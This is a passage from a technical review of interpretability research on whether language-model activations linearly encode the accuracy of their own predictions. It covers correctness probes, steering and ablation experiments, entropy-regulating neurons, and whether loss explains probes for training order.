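Pythia-1.4B had the signal early in training but lost it, scoring 0.314 at step 1,000 and 0.106 at step 143,000. Pythia-1B dropped to 0.134 at step 16,000 but finished at 0.246. Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in the 1.4B configuration and preserved it in the 1B configuration. However, Pythia-1.4B had recovered to 0.214 at step 64,000, so it would have counted among the models that keep the signal if training had stopped there.

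Carmichael presents the drop as a setback for anyone who wants to monitor a model through its activations. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem suggests a more favourable interpretation, in which the model has learned to use the signal in its output, leaving less for a probe to add. Pythia-1.4B did end up predicting text better than Pythia-1B. If this interpretation is right, entropy should also have become a better predictor of loss over the same part of training, which we wouldn't expect if the information had disappeared.

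Too little data can also make a signal seem absent. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 entries, probes scored between 0.145 and 0.153 with 150 to 450 tokens per entry. The score jumped to 0.215 at 600 tokens per entry and was still rising at 1,000, where it reached 0.248. The threshold is therefore between about 403,000 and 538,000 tokens. Repeating the fits did not reveal the problem, because every probe fell short by about the same amount. With 150 tokens per entry, the standard deviation across fits was only 0.005.

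Carmichael's standard budget of 350 tokens per entry, or about 358,000 tokens for Pythia-410M, would have been too low for this model. According to Carmichael, the low-scoring models still score low at budgets well above the threshold, and the two Llama models had more than a million tokens each. GPT-2, however, showed a clear signal with about 270,000. Because the amount needed varies so much, a low score is convincing only if a curve shows that the score has stopped rising with more data.

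The fitting procedure can fail for other reasons too. A probe for Llama-3.2-1B fitted on Wikipedia scored 0.159 on C4, a collection of web pages, whereas a probe fitted on C4 scored −0.046. A useful linear direction existed, but the fit on C4 didn't find it. Carmichael counts such failures as evidence that the method does not produce false signals, but they also show that it can miss a real one.

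### Why a right answer is a different target

Users of a model usually care less about its loss on the next token than about whether its whole answer is right. Token loss measures how well the model predicts a particular text, while correctness depends on the facts and on who grades the answer, so the two can differ widely. A model asked for the capital of France might be equally likely to begin with "Paris", "The" or "It", which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats even if every continuation names Paris. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, so the entropy is close to zero even though the answer is wrong.

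*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether or not the answers were correct. Sampling several answers to the same question and measuring their disagreement gave a useful signal where token entropy had not.

Entropy also doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text has many reasonable continuations. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) separates these cases by checking whether a larger model is confident about a token on which a small model is uncertain. Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC, the usual score for probes with a yes-or-no target, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case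 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small model may still be well calibrated. If it gives two tokens 50% each because it lacks knowledge, it can still be right half the time, and knowing why it is uncertain would not improve the forecast of its loss. Activations can therefore contain information that the output lacks without predicting the loss any better.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the loss-prediction theorem for targets that are simply right or wrong. A probe can beat a classifier's own estimate of its error rate only if the classifier is not multicalibrated. For a language model's whole answers, that estimate is hard to obtain. An answer's probability is spread over every possible wording, so measuring it usually means sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens,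 Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a model whose answers are calibrated by meaning must implicitly have such an estimate before it starts to answer. If so, a probe could read the estimate in one step, without sampling.

### Predicting correctness before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such an estimate in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe direction is the average activation for questions the model got right minus the average for those it got wrong. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and other TriviaQA questions to fit the direction, then tested it on questions about new subjects without refitting. One baseline was a classifier trained on an OpenAI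 model's embeddings of the question text instead of the activations. The table gives AUROC for three of the models.

| Model | Predictor | TriviaQA | Countries of cities | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question text | 0.852 | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Activations | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
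| Qwen 2.5 7B | Question text | 0.807 | 0.708 | 0.400 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Activations | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Question text | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.573 |

On trivia, predictions from the question text alone often beat the probe, presumably because some topics are harder than others. The probe did better when the subject changed. Its scores were poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of each network. Some models answered "I don't know" without being told they could. The questions that got this answer tended to lie at the low end of the direction, below questions the models attempted and got wrong.

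The direction transferred poorly from trivia to GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical word problems. It was close to useless there, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 in all six models. Activations can still contain information about success in mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got better results by fitting probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. Their probes for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average AUROC of 0.84 over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the problem.

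In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the probe became less accurate as the model did better. From the low to the high setting, the share of problems solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's average AUROC across three benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64. At the high setting, the model solved all but two of the 30 problems (93.3%) in one of those benchmarks, AIME 2025, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A separate test on 2,975 competition problems gives more reliable evidence of the same trend: the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

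A plausible explanation is that when the reasoning is longer, more of the outcome is decided after the probe is applied. A lower failure rate also leaves less variation to predict.

The competition problems also came with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the same activations predicted these ratings much better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Part of the gap may reflect noise, since Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated GPT-OSS's success rates from only five attempts per problem. But some of a correctness probe's score could come from detecting problems that are hard for people. In GPT-OSS, the probes still predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did, so they were not just measuring human difficulty.

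Simpler properties of a problem can also help a probe. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would succeed. The paper therefore used regression to remove the linear effect of prompt length from each of the 2,560 entries in the activation before fitting a probe. The same kind of adjustment could remove the effect of output confidence.

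### One direction or several

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) fitted a separate linear classifier for each of 16 datasets, at every layer of nine models, to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The directions for different datasets were usually close to perpendicular, and a classifier fitted on one dataset often did little better than chance on another. This suggests that the models don't have a single estimate of their own reliability. If they did, probes fitted on different subjects should find much the same direction. Some related datasets were exceptions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the direction from each of three sets of mathematical word problems also predicted correctness on the other two.

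For Llama-3.2-1B, the classifiers were right 86% of the time on PopQA, a set of factual questions, 72% on TriviaQA and 44% on GSM8K. Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is the right comparison only if the model answers half the questions correctly. If a small model gets most of a hard dataset wrong, always predicting failure would also score well. They report the best layer for each dataset, which makes the 44% more surprising and suggests that some test sets were small.

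Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate signals. Two probes with thousands of weights can point in very different directions and still give similar estimates, because the entries of an activation are correlated and because much of each direction is noise when there are few examples. The failure to transfer is better evidence, though it may partly reflect what the probes learned from each dataset, such as which topics the model knows well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found mostly perpendicular directions for their narrower datasets, yet the direction from their varied trivia questions worked on most of their other datasets. A broad training set probably makes it harder for a probe to rely on one subject's peculiarities.

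Cohen and colleagues' classifiers did best between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results on depth were similar. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent signal in their 70-billion-parameter model. Cohen and colleagues saw no steady improvement with scale, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the two results don't contradict each other.

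### Probes and output confidence on the same answers

None of these correctness studies compares its probes with the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so the probes' high scores could come from information that the output also provides. Three papers from autumn 2026 make more direct comparisons. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tries to predict which families of physics problems expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) predicts whether generated code is correct, both for an ordinary language model and DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two probes with four confidence scores based on the model's outputs. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome,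 so lower is better.

| Comparison | Measure | Linear probe | Best output-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidence Without Cause* | AUROC | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, DiffuCoder | AUROC | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Qwen2.5-Coder | AUROC | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | Brier score | 0.184 | 0.187 |

The probe does slightly better in three rows and worse in one. In the physics study, which has the largest gap, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from −0.074 to 0.141, because there were only 135 families of problems. Adding activations to a model that already combined the other predictors raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that increase also includes zero, though barely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the ranking depends on the measure. After recalibration,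 the output-based scores generally matched actual accuracy more closely than the probes did.

Evidence from both single tokens and whole answers suggests that forward-looking probes mostly pick up output confidence. For single tokens, activations in many models, including Llama-3.2-1B, carry some signal that output confidence doesn't explain, but it is small and shrinks further as the controls improve. For whole answers, probes and output confidence are about equally accurate. The probe can still be useful because it can read the activation before the model has written anything, whereas the confidence of an answer is available only after the answer is written.

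The probe and the output can also predict the loss equally well while containing different information. A better test, as in conditional probing, is to add the activation to a good output-based predictor and check whether held-out error falls. For next-token loss in Llama-3.2-1B, this test requires three predictors, all scored by squared error on the same documents.

| Predictor of the next loss | What an improvement over the row above would mean |
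|---|---|
| Entropy, exactly as the model gives it | This is the starting point |
| A curve fitted to entropy, highest probability and other summaries of the output | The probabilities are wrong in a way that the output alone reveals |
| The same summaries plus the activation | The activation predicts loss in a way that these summaries do not |

Squared error avoids the problem with ranks, because if a model's probabilities are correct in every context, nothing computed from the context can predict the loss with lower squared error than entropy does. The theorem also provides a second check on any improvement in the last row. If the activation shows where the model's probabilities are wrong, a small correction based on it should lower the model's loss on new text.

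## Testing whether the model uses the signal

The layers at "all" can estimate how well the model predicted "all" only after that prediction has been made, so the estimate can't improve it. Training would favour keeping the estimate only if it helped with later tokens. It might help by indicating how reliable the text is, or by helping the model revise its inferences about the text. The estimate could also be a by-product with no use.

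### What a record of past accuracy could be for

If a document has just called Rome the capital of France, its next factual claim is more likely to be wrong as well, so a model should be less sure that the text will state the correct fact. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a toy version of this situation. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The first attribute therefore shows whether to expect a correct second one. When there are many possible attributes, using this information lowers the loss on the second one by

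−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 if half the texts are true and 0.056 if 99% are.

A one-layer transformer can get this benefit by comparing its prediction with the actual token. Attention combines the first two tokens by adding the attribute that "France" predicts and subtracting the observed attribute. A second pair of terms does the same for the subject. If all four terms have size 1, they cancel after "France, Paris", while "France, Rome" leaves four separate terms with a combined length of 2. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller length after a true statement, which makes the logits larger and the next prediction more confident.

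Ravfogel and colleagues also trained such models from scratch with ρ at 0.99. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. A linear signal for truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches, roughly when the models became less confident after a false attribute. When ρ was exactly 1, so the signal was not useful, it never appeared in these models.

In Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, false context also lowered the probability of the correct answer, which was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the model's average activations for true and false sentences tended to raise that probability again. But in the toy texts a false attribute is always a surprising token, whereas ordinary text contains many words that are surprising and true. The Llama result is therefore evidence that the model uses a signal for truth, which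 may differ from a record of how well it predicted each token.

A record could also come from Bayesian updating. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) uses the example of a text that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle gives each stage of the cycle a probability of 1/3. When a digit arrives, Bayes' rule updates these beliefs:

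new belief in a stage = probability of the digit and that stage together / probability of the digit

If the digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 (1/3 × 1 = 1/3) or the random digit (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). These add up to 1/2, the probability the reader had given to seeing a 1. Dividing each by 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 that it was the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it was the random digit. The denominator is the probability of the correct token, so a model that updates this way computes the quantity whose logarithm a backward-looking probe estimates.

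The experiment in that post trained a four-layer transformer on a different three-state process, for which the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear regression on the final residual stream recovered the pattern. When the inputs were shuffled among the beliefs, the regression returned the same central point every time. This is good evidence that the model represents the beliefs, but the experiment did not test how the model updates them.

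A model may not need to keep the denominator either. Dividing every belief by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so the model can delay the division or do it implicitly. The finished beliefs do not contain the denominator. Suppose the second digit is also 1, which the reader gave a probability of 1/3. The reader now knows that the next digit is 0. Someone who already knew that the random digit was due would have given that 1 a probability of 1/2, but would now know the same thing. On this account, a record of past accuracy might matter only while the layers revise the beliefs.

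Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how a model could learn a feature that does not help at the position where a probe finds it. They split the training gradient, which determines how the weights change, into three parts. For the vector at "all", these are:

| Part of the gradient | Where it comes from |
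|---|---|
| Direct | The prediction of the token after "all", through the vector at "all" |
| Pre-cached | Predictions at later positions that draw on the vector at "all" |
| Shared | All paths that bypass this vector but train the same weights |

The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others where it doesn't help. Rofin and colleagues demonstrated this with a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes could still read those squares, though less accurately than the others. The direct influence on them was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the shared influence was clearly positive (2.93 to 9.91). The pre-cached influence was positive but smaller (0.55 to 3.05). Similarly, a record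 of past accuracy might help after a few unusual tokens and be present everywhere else only because the weights are the same.

### Removing, patching and steering the record

Drori's note, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, reports no experiment that changes the activations, so it does not show whether Llama-3.2-1B uses the signal the probe reads. Three kinds of intervention could test this, and all three should start from a probe for log-probability rather than the raw logit.

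The first is to remove the record and measure the loss on later tokens. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for a single direction is

h′ = h − (ŵ · h) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. This makes the old probe return the same value everywhere, but a new probe may still find the record. Suppose the activation has two entries, the first containing the record plus some unrelated noise and the second containing the same noise. The perfect probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). After the removal, both entries equal half the record plus the noise. A more thorough edit subtracts along the direction in which the activations vary with the record:

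h′ = h − c (w · h) / (w · c)

Here the activations have a mean of zero, and c lists each entry's covariance with the record. In the example, c points along (1, 0), and the edit leaves only the noise. A probe refitted to the edited activations should then have a held-out R² of about zero.

Almost any edit raises the loss a little, so the result needs controls. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) is a good example. It removed a 20-dimensional subspace from the output of attention heads that write a token's position into that subspace, which raised the next-token loss by 0.0117. Removing the same subspace from heads that do not write to it raised the loss by 0.0003, and removing a random subspace of the same size raised it by 0.0011. The first increase was largest for tokens inside numbers (0.028) and negligible for punctuation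 (0.002), which gives some idea of what the model used the position information for. For the accuracy record, the random directions should also have about as much variance as the record, since removing a direction along which activations barely vary will have little effect.

The second intervention changes the state at t − 1 while keeping the token at t fixed. It uses two texts that end in the same two tokens, such as "So long and thanks for all" and "He did not much care for all". After a chosen layer, the vector at "for" in the first text is replaced with the one from the second, and the remaining layers run on the result. If the readout at "all" moves towards its value in the second text, those layers are comparing the token with the state at the previous position. If the readout doesn't move, they must be estimating the token's probability from something else, such as earlier positions.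 Patching "for" after the last layer should have no effect, so it is a useful check of the code.

However, the patch also changes everything else that "for" carries about its context. To test whether the record affects later predictions, one would leave "for" alone and copy only the record at "all":

h′ = h₁ + (ŵ · h₂ − ŵ · h₁) ŵ

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors at "all" in the two texts. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used the same method on a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. It copied in the components that encode a digit as already present in a cell's row, column and box. The model had been about to place that digit in the cell, and the patch changed its top prediction in 99% of cases. A result this clear would settle whether a model uses the accuracy record.

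The third intervention adds a multiple of the probe's direction and measures output entropy. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Intervention | Record of how reliable the text is | Part of a belief update | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the record | Later loss rises, especially after a run of unusually surprising or unsurprising tokens | Later loss rises if the removal comes before the update is complete | Loss rises no more than in the controls |
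| Copy the record at t from another text | Confidence in later predictions moves towards that of the other text | Later predictions change, but not always in confidence | No more effect than copying a random direction |
| Steer towards greater surprise | Entropy rises | Entropy may rise or fall | No consistent change |

The prediction for belief updates in the last row follows from the digit example. After the first 1, the reader gives a second 1 a probability of 1/3, and the entropy of the next digit is 0.64. If the second 1 comes, which is the more surprising outcome, the reader knows what follows and the entropy drops to 0, whereas the other digit raises it to 0.69. So under exact Bayesian updating, a surprising token does not always make the next prediction less certain.

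The table omits patching the state at t − 1 because that test shows how the model makes the record, and the model could make it the same way under all three explanations.

It also matters which predictions change. Rofin and colleagues compare the effect of an edit on later predictions with its effect on the next one:

Q = total change in the predictions after the next one / change in the next prediction

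They measure change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A high Q suggests that the feature mainly serves later positions. But a by-product can have any Q, because both changes may be tiny, so the two changes should also be reported separately.

### Steering a larger Llama towards surprise

G. and Lindsey have carried out the steering test on Llama-3.1-70B. They first measured how the model reacts when the text itself contains a more or less surprising token. The change in output entropy roughly followed a straight line:

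(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H and H′ are the entropy before and after the token, and S is the token's surprise. For example, if H is 2, S is 3 and a is 0.2, entropy rises by 10% plus β. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and chat models. On web text β was close to zero in both, so even a model trained only to predict text tends to become less certain after a token that is more surprising than expected.

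They then left the text unchanged and steered the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the average activation for a given level of surprise. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. For comparison, they steered towards the averages for different levels of output entropy. This changed the entropy only marginally, even though those averages also formed an ordered curve.

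This result is the most direct evidence that a language model uses a backward-looking record of its accuracy, and it matches what the reliability explanation predicts. It does not rule out other influences, because surprising tokens are also rarer on average, and steering towards their average activation changes everything that distinguishes them from other tokens. G. and Lindsey also do not know how the surprise representation affects entropy.

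It is also unclear whether the result extends to Llama-3.2-1B. G. and Lindsey were trying to explain why chat models are more confident when reading their own text than when reading another model's. That effect grew with model size and was essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters.

The 70-billion-parameter model seems to use the surprise representation to adjust its confidence, but a different signal to answer questions about its own text. G. and Lindsey asked the chat model whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They could change its verdict by replacing the activations that later tokens read from the user's question with those from a different question. The verdict stayed the same when they kept only the part of this change along the surprise and entropy directions. The rest of the change reproduced the full effect.

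### Neurons that regulate output entropy

Researchers know more about the final step, in which a model adjusts its output entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a few neurons in the last layer do this. (A neuron here is one entry in the middle of an MLP.) These entropy neurons write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they barely affect the logits directly. But they make the final vector longer, so the normalisation step shrinks the rest of it, and the logits shrink too. If this halves the logits 5, 3 and 1 from the earlier example, their order stays the same, but the probability of "all" falls from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

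They tested one such neuron in GPT-2 Small by giving the model the same 100 tokens of web text twice in a row. The model predicts the second copy with high confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy during the second fell by up to 70%. The neuron thus normally lowers the model's confidence, which raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right but reduces it a lot when the prediction is wrong. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy.

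*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later confirmed that entropy neurons need the normalisation step to affect entropy. Disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Disabling them in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation changed neither.

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model also adjusts its confidence through normalisation, so a record of past accuracy could plausibly act through entropy neurons. But the signal in the GPT-2 experiment was repetition, and the neuron was most active when the model was predicting well. It made the model less confident after success, the opposite of what the reliability explanation predicts. Steering the accuracy record while measuring these neurons would show whether they respond to it.

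### Uncertainty, stated confidence and error detection

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models produce their answers and their uncertainty in the same places. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. Then they blanked out the subject of the question and restored the original activations at one location at a time. If the places are the same, a restoration that brings the probability of the correct answer halfway back to its original value should also bring the probe's confidence halfway back. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variance in the restored probability.

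Teplica and colleagues also switched off one attention block or MLP at a time. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy less well, with a median R² of 0.33, but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that answers and uncertainty largely share circuits. However, the probe reads the same final vector that produces the answer, so damage to the answer would probably affect the probe even if the model made no use of the estimate. The results are therefore compatible with the estimate being a by-product.

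Stated confidence is a better test of whether the model uses the signal, because the model has to produce the estimate itself. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own answer and asked it to rate its confidence. The request for a rating came after a line break that followed the answer, so the vector at the line break cannot depend on the request.

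Steering the line-break vector towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Replacing the line-break vector with one from a less confident answer lowered the rating more than swapping vectors between two equally confident answers did. In tests with a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, and blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, compared with about 10% in a control.

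Gemma therefore evaluates its answer before it is asked for a rating, and uses the result later. The evaluation is of an answer it has already given, but it contains much more information than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

Probes could also read confidence from the token just after the line break, although steering and patching there had no effect. The same was true of the last token before the answer, where the probes did worse, with an R² of about 0.2.

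A failed ablation can be as misleading as a good probe score. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to judge whether its answers were correct. They scored the judgements by d′, which measures how well a yes or no separates right answers from wrong ones and is 0 for guessing. Replacing the answer's embeddings with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the line-break vector at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss.

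Yet when they left the answer intact and replaced only the line-break vector with an average, nothing changed, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Replacing that token's vector at layer 27 gave a d′ of 0.82, and replacing both vectors gave 0.31. If removing the accuracy record from one position or layer of Llama-3.2-1B had no effect on later loss, the model might be relying on another copy. The result would be evidence that the record is a by-product only if new probes also failed to find it at neighbouring positions and in later layers.

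### Near-perfect decoding without correction

Even when a probe reads a signal almost perfectly, editing the activations may do little to improve the model's output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two models 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of these hazards, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, makes its predictions through a layer of named medical concepts that users can switch on or off. Basu and colleagues tried to correct the models' errors in four ways:

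| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: switch off hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: switch off random concepts (control) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related features to their level in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patch layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
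| Qwen: steer layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method left 60 of Qwen's 79 errors uncorrected. Basu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the information a model encodes and the answers it gives, but the probe may overstate how much information about hazards Qwen encoded. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the doctor's cases from the real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83.

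The steering vector also differed from the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases. It pointed from the average missed hazard to the average detected one, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.50 (1 would mean the same direction). The poor corrections therefore do not prove that Qwen ignores the information the probe found.

Steering Llama-3.2-1B along an accuracy direction will raise the same problems of interpretation, so the experiment should compare that direction with random ones at every strength and count the predictions that get worse as well as those that improve. In Basu and colleagues' study, a random direction at strength 1 corrected seven missed hazards, two more than the steering vector did at the same strength.

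## Whether loss explains the probe for training order

If activations contain a record of how well the model predicted recent tokens, a probe for another property that correlates with loss may succeed by reading that record. Drori ran the Llama-3.2-1B experiment on the suspicion that this explains the finding in *Fresh in memory* that the model's activations reveal when it learned about something.

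### Six datasets in a known order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger started with questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an alias, a random string of three tokens, so that the model couldn't use facts about these people from its earlier training. A typical question was "When was sjdhf born?" They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group at a time, with five epochs (passes through the data) per group.

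The probes read activations from a question that was not in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", without an answer. Each probe was a logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no labels, trained to distinguish the aliases of two groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising which alias belonged to which group.

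Probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy. They were most accurate at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question, in layers 8 to 16. The average activations of the six groups also fell along a line in training order, and the lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed the training in three further runs. When they trained the model on one group again as a seventh stage, that group's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average towards that end. Finally, they trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. This training treated all the groups the same, but probes could still distinguish the first from the last about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

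### The argument from loss

In *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, Drori suggested a possible alternative explanation, that a probe trained to separate early from late aliases does so by reading the model's loss. This explanation assumes that the model has a lower loss on data it saw recently and that its loss is linearly readable from its activations.

There is good evidence for the first premise. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the order of examples in the pretraining data of Pythia and OLMo models with the likelihood that the finished models gave them. Later examples tended to have higher likelihoods, so the order can help show that one model derives from another. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) plots how this happens. After OLMo-2 7B trained once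 on a new text, its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then gradually rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 as training continued on other text.

A model can have lower loss on earlier training data than on the most recent data. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured finished models' loss on the batches they had trained on. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, loss was lowest on batches from before the drop. This probably doesn't apply to the six-stage model, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, the other setting that strongly affected the pattern.

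It is less clear whether the difference in loss is large enough to explain the probe's accuracy. Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations of only 0.001 to 0.1 between training order and likelihood in pretraining. If the trend is linear and the scatter is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.1 would let a probe that read loss perfectly separate the first sixth of the data from the last sixth with only 56% accuracy. To reach 90%, the average log-probabilities of the two groups must be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, or 3.3 if the probe recovers only 60% of the variance within each group.

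Fine-tuning might produce a gap that large. The model sees each alias 20 times within one stage (in four questions over five epochs). Random strings of equal length also probably vary less in likelihood than natural text does. *Fresh in memory* does not report the gap.

The relevant loss would have to be on the alias, since the rest of the question is the same for every alias and there is no answer. The first token of an alias is nearly unpredictable, but a model that has memorized "sjdhf" can predict the second and third tokens from the first. This explanation assumes that the fine-tuning loss covered the questions as well as the answers, which the paper's list of settings doesn't specify. A backward-looking probe at the end of the alias could then detect the difference in loss directly. At the end of the question, the token just read is the same in every prompt, so attention would have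 to carry information about the loss forward from the alias.

Most of the other results fit this account. Training on a group again, or for longer, should lower its loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that the parallel lines suggest the direction existed before fine-tuning, as a general-purpose record of loss would. The 63% after mixed training is also compatible with this account, because it requires a gap of only about 0.7 standard deviations. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small models on children's stories for up to ten epochs, reshuffling the data each time, and the final likelihoods still correlated with the data order in many earlier epochs. Those correlations were statistically significant but may have been too small to give 63%.

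In another run, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put every alias in both training stages, with different questions about it in each. Probes could then tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and that signal disappeared after mixed training. The strong signal therefore seems to depend on when the model saw the alias, rather than the exact question. We would expect this if the probe read the likelihood of the alias tokens, but also if the model stored the alias's recency in some other way.

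### What the controls matched

*Fresh in memory* already included controls for explanations of this kind, which balanced the data used to fit the probe. To balance entropy, for example, one divides its range into bins and discards aliases until each bin contains as many early aliases as late ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model fine-tuned in two stages and balanced several statistics at once, so that combinations of values were balanced too.

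Balancing leaves less data, which can lower accuracy by itself. A second probe, fitted after discarding the same number of aliases at random, controls for this. Only a drop below this second probe's accuracy counts as an effect of balancing.

| Statistics balanced together | Do they score the tokens that actually came? | Effect beyond random discarding, over the last ten positions |
|---|---|---|
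| Activation: length, largest entry, mean, spread and two measures of shape | No | Lower accuracy at two or three positions |
| Logits: entropy, highest logit, log of the summed exponentials and the same four summaries | No | Lower accuracy at two positions, by more than for activations |
| Earlier tokens: their likelihoods, cumulative entropy, lowest and highest entropy | Likelihoods only | Almost none at most positions |
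| Twenty sampled continuations: uncertainty, diversity and length | No | A few percentage points at most positions |

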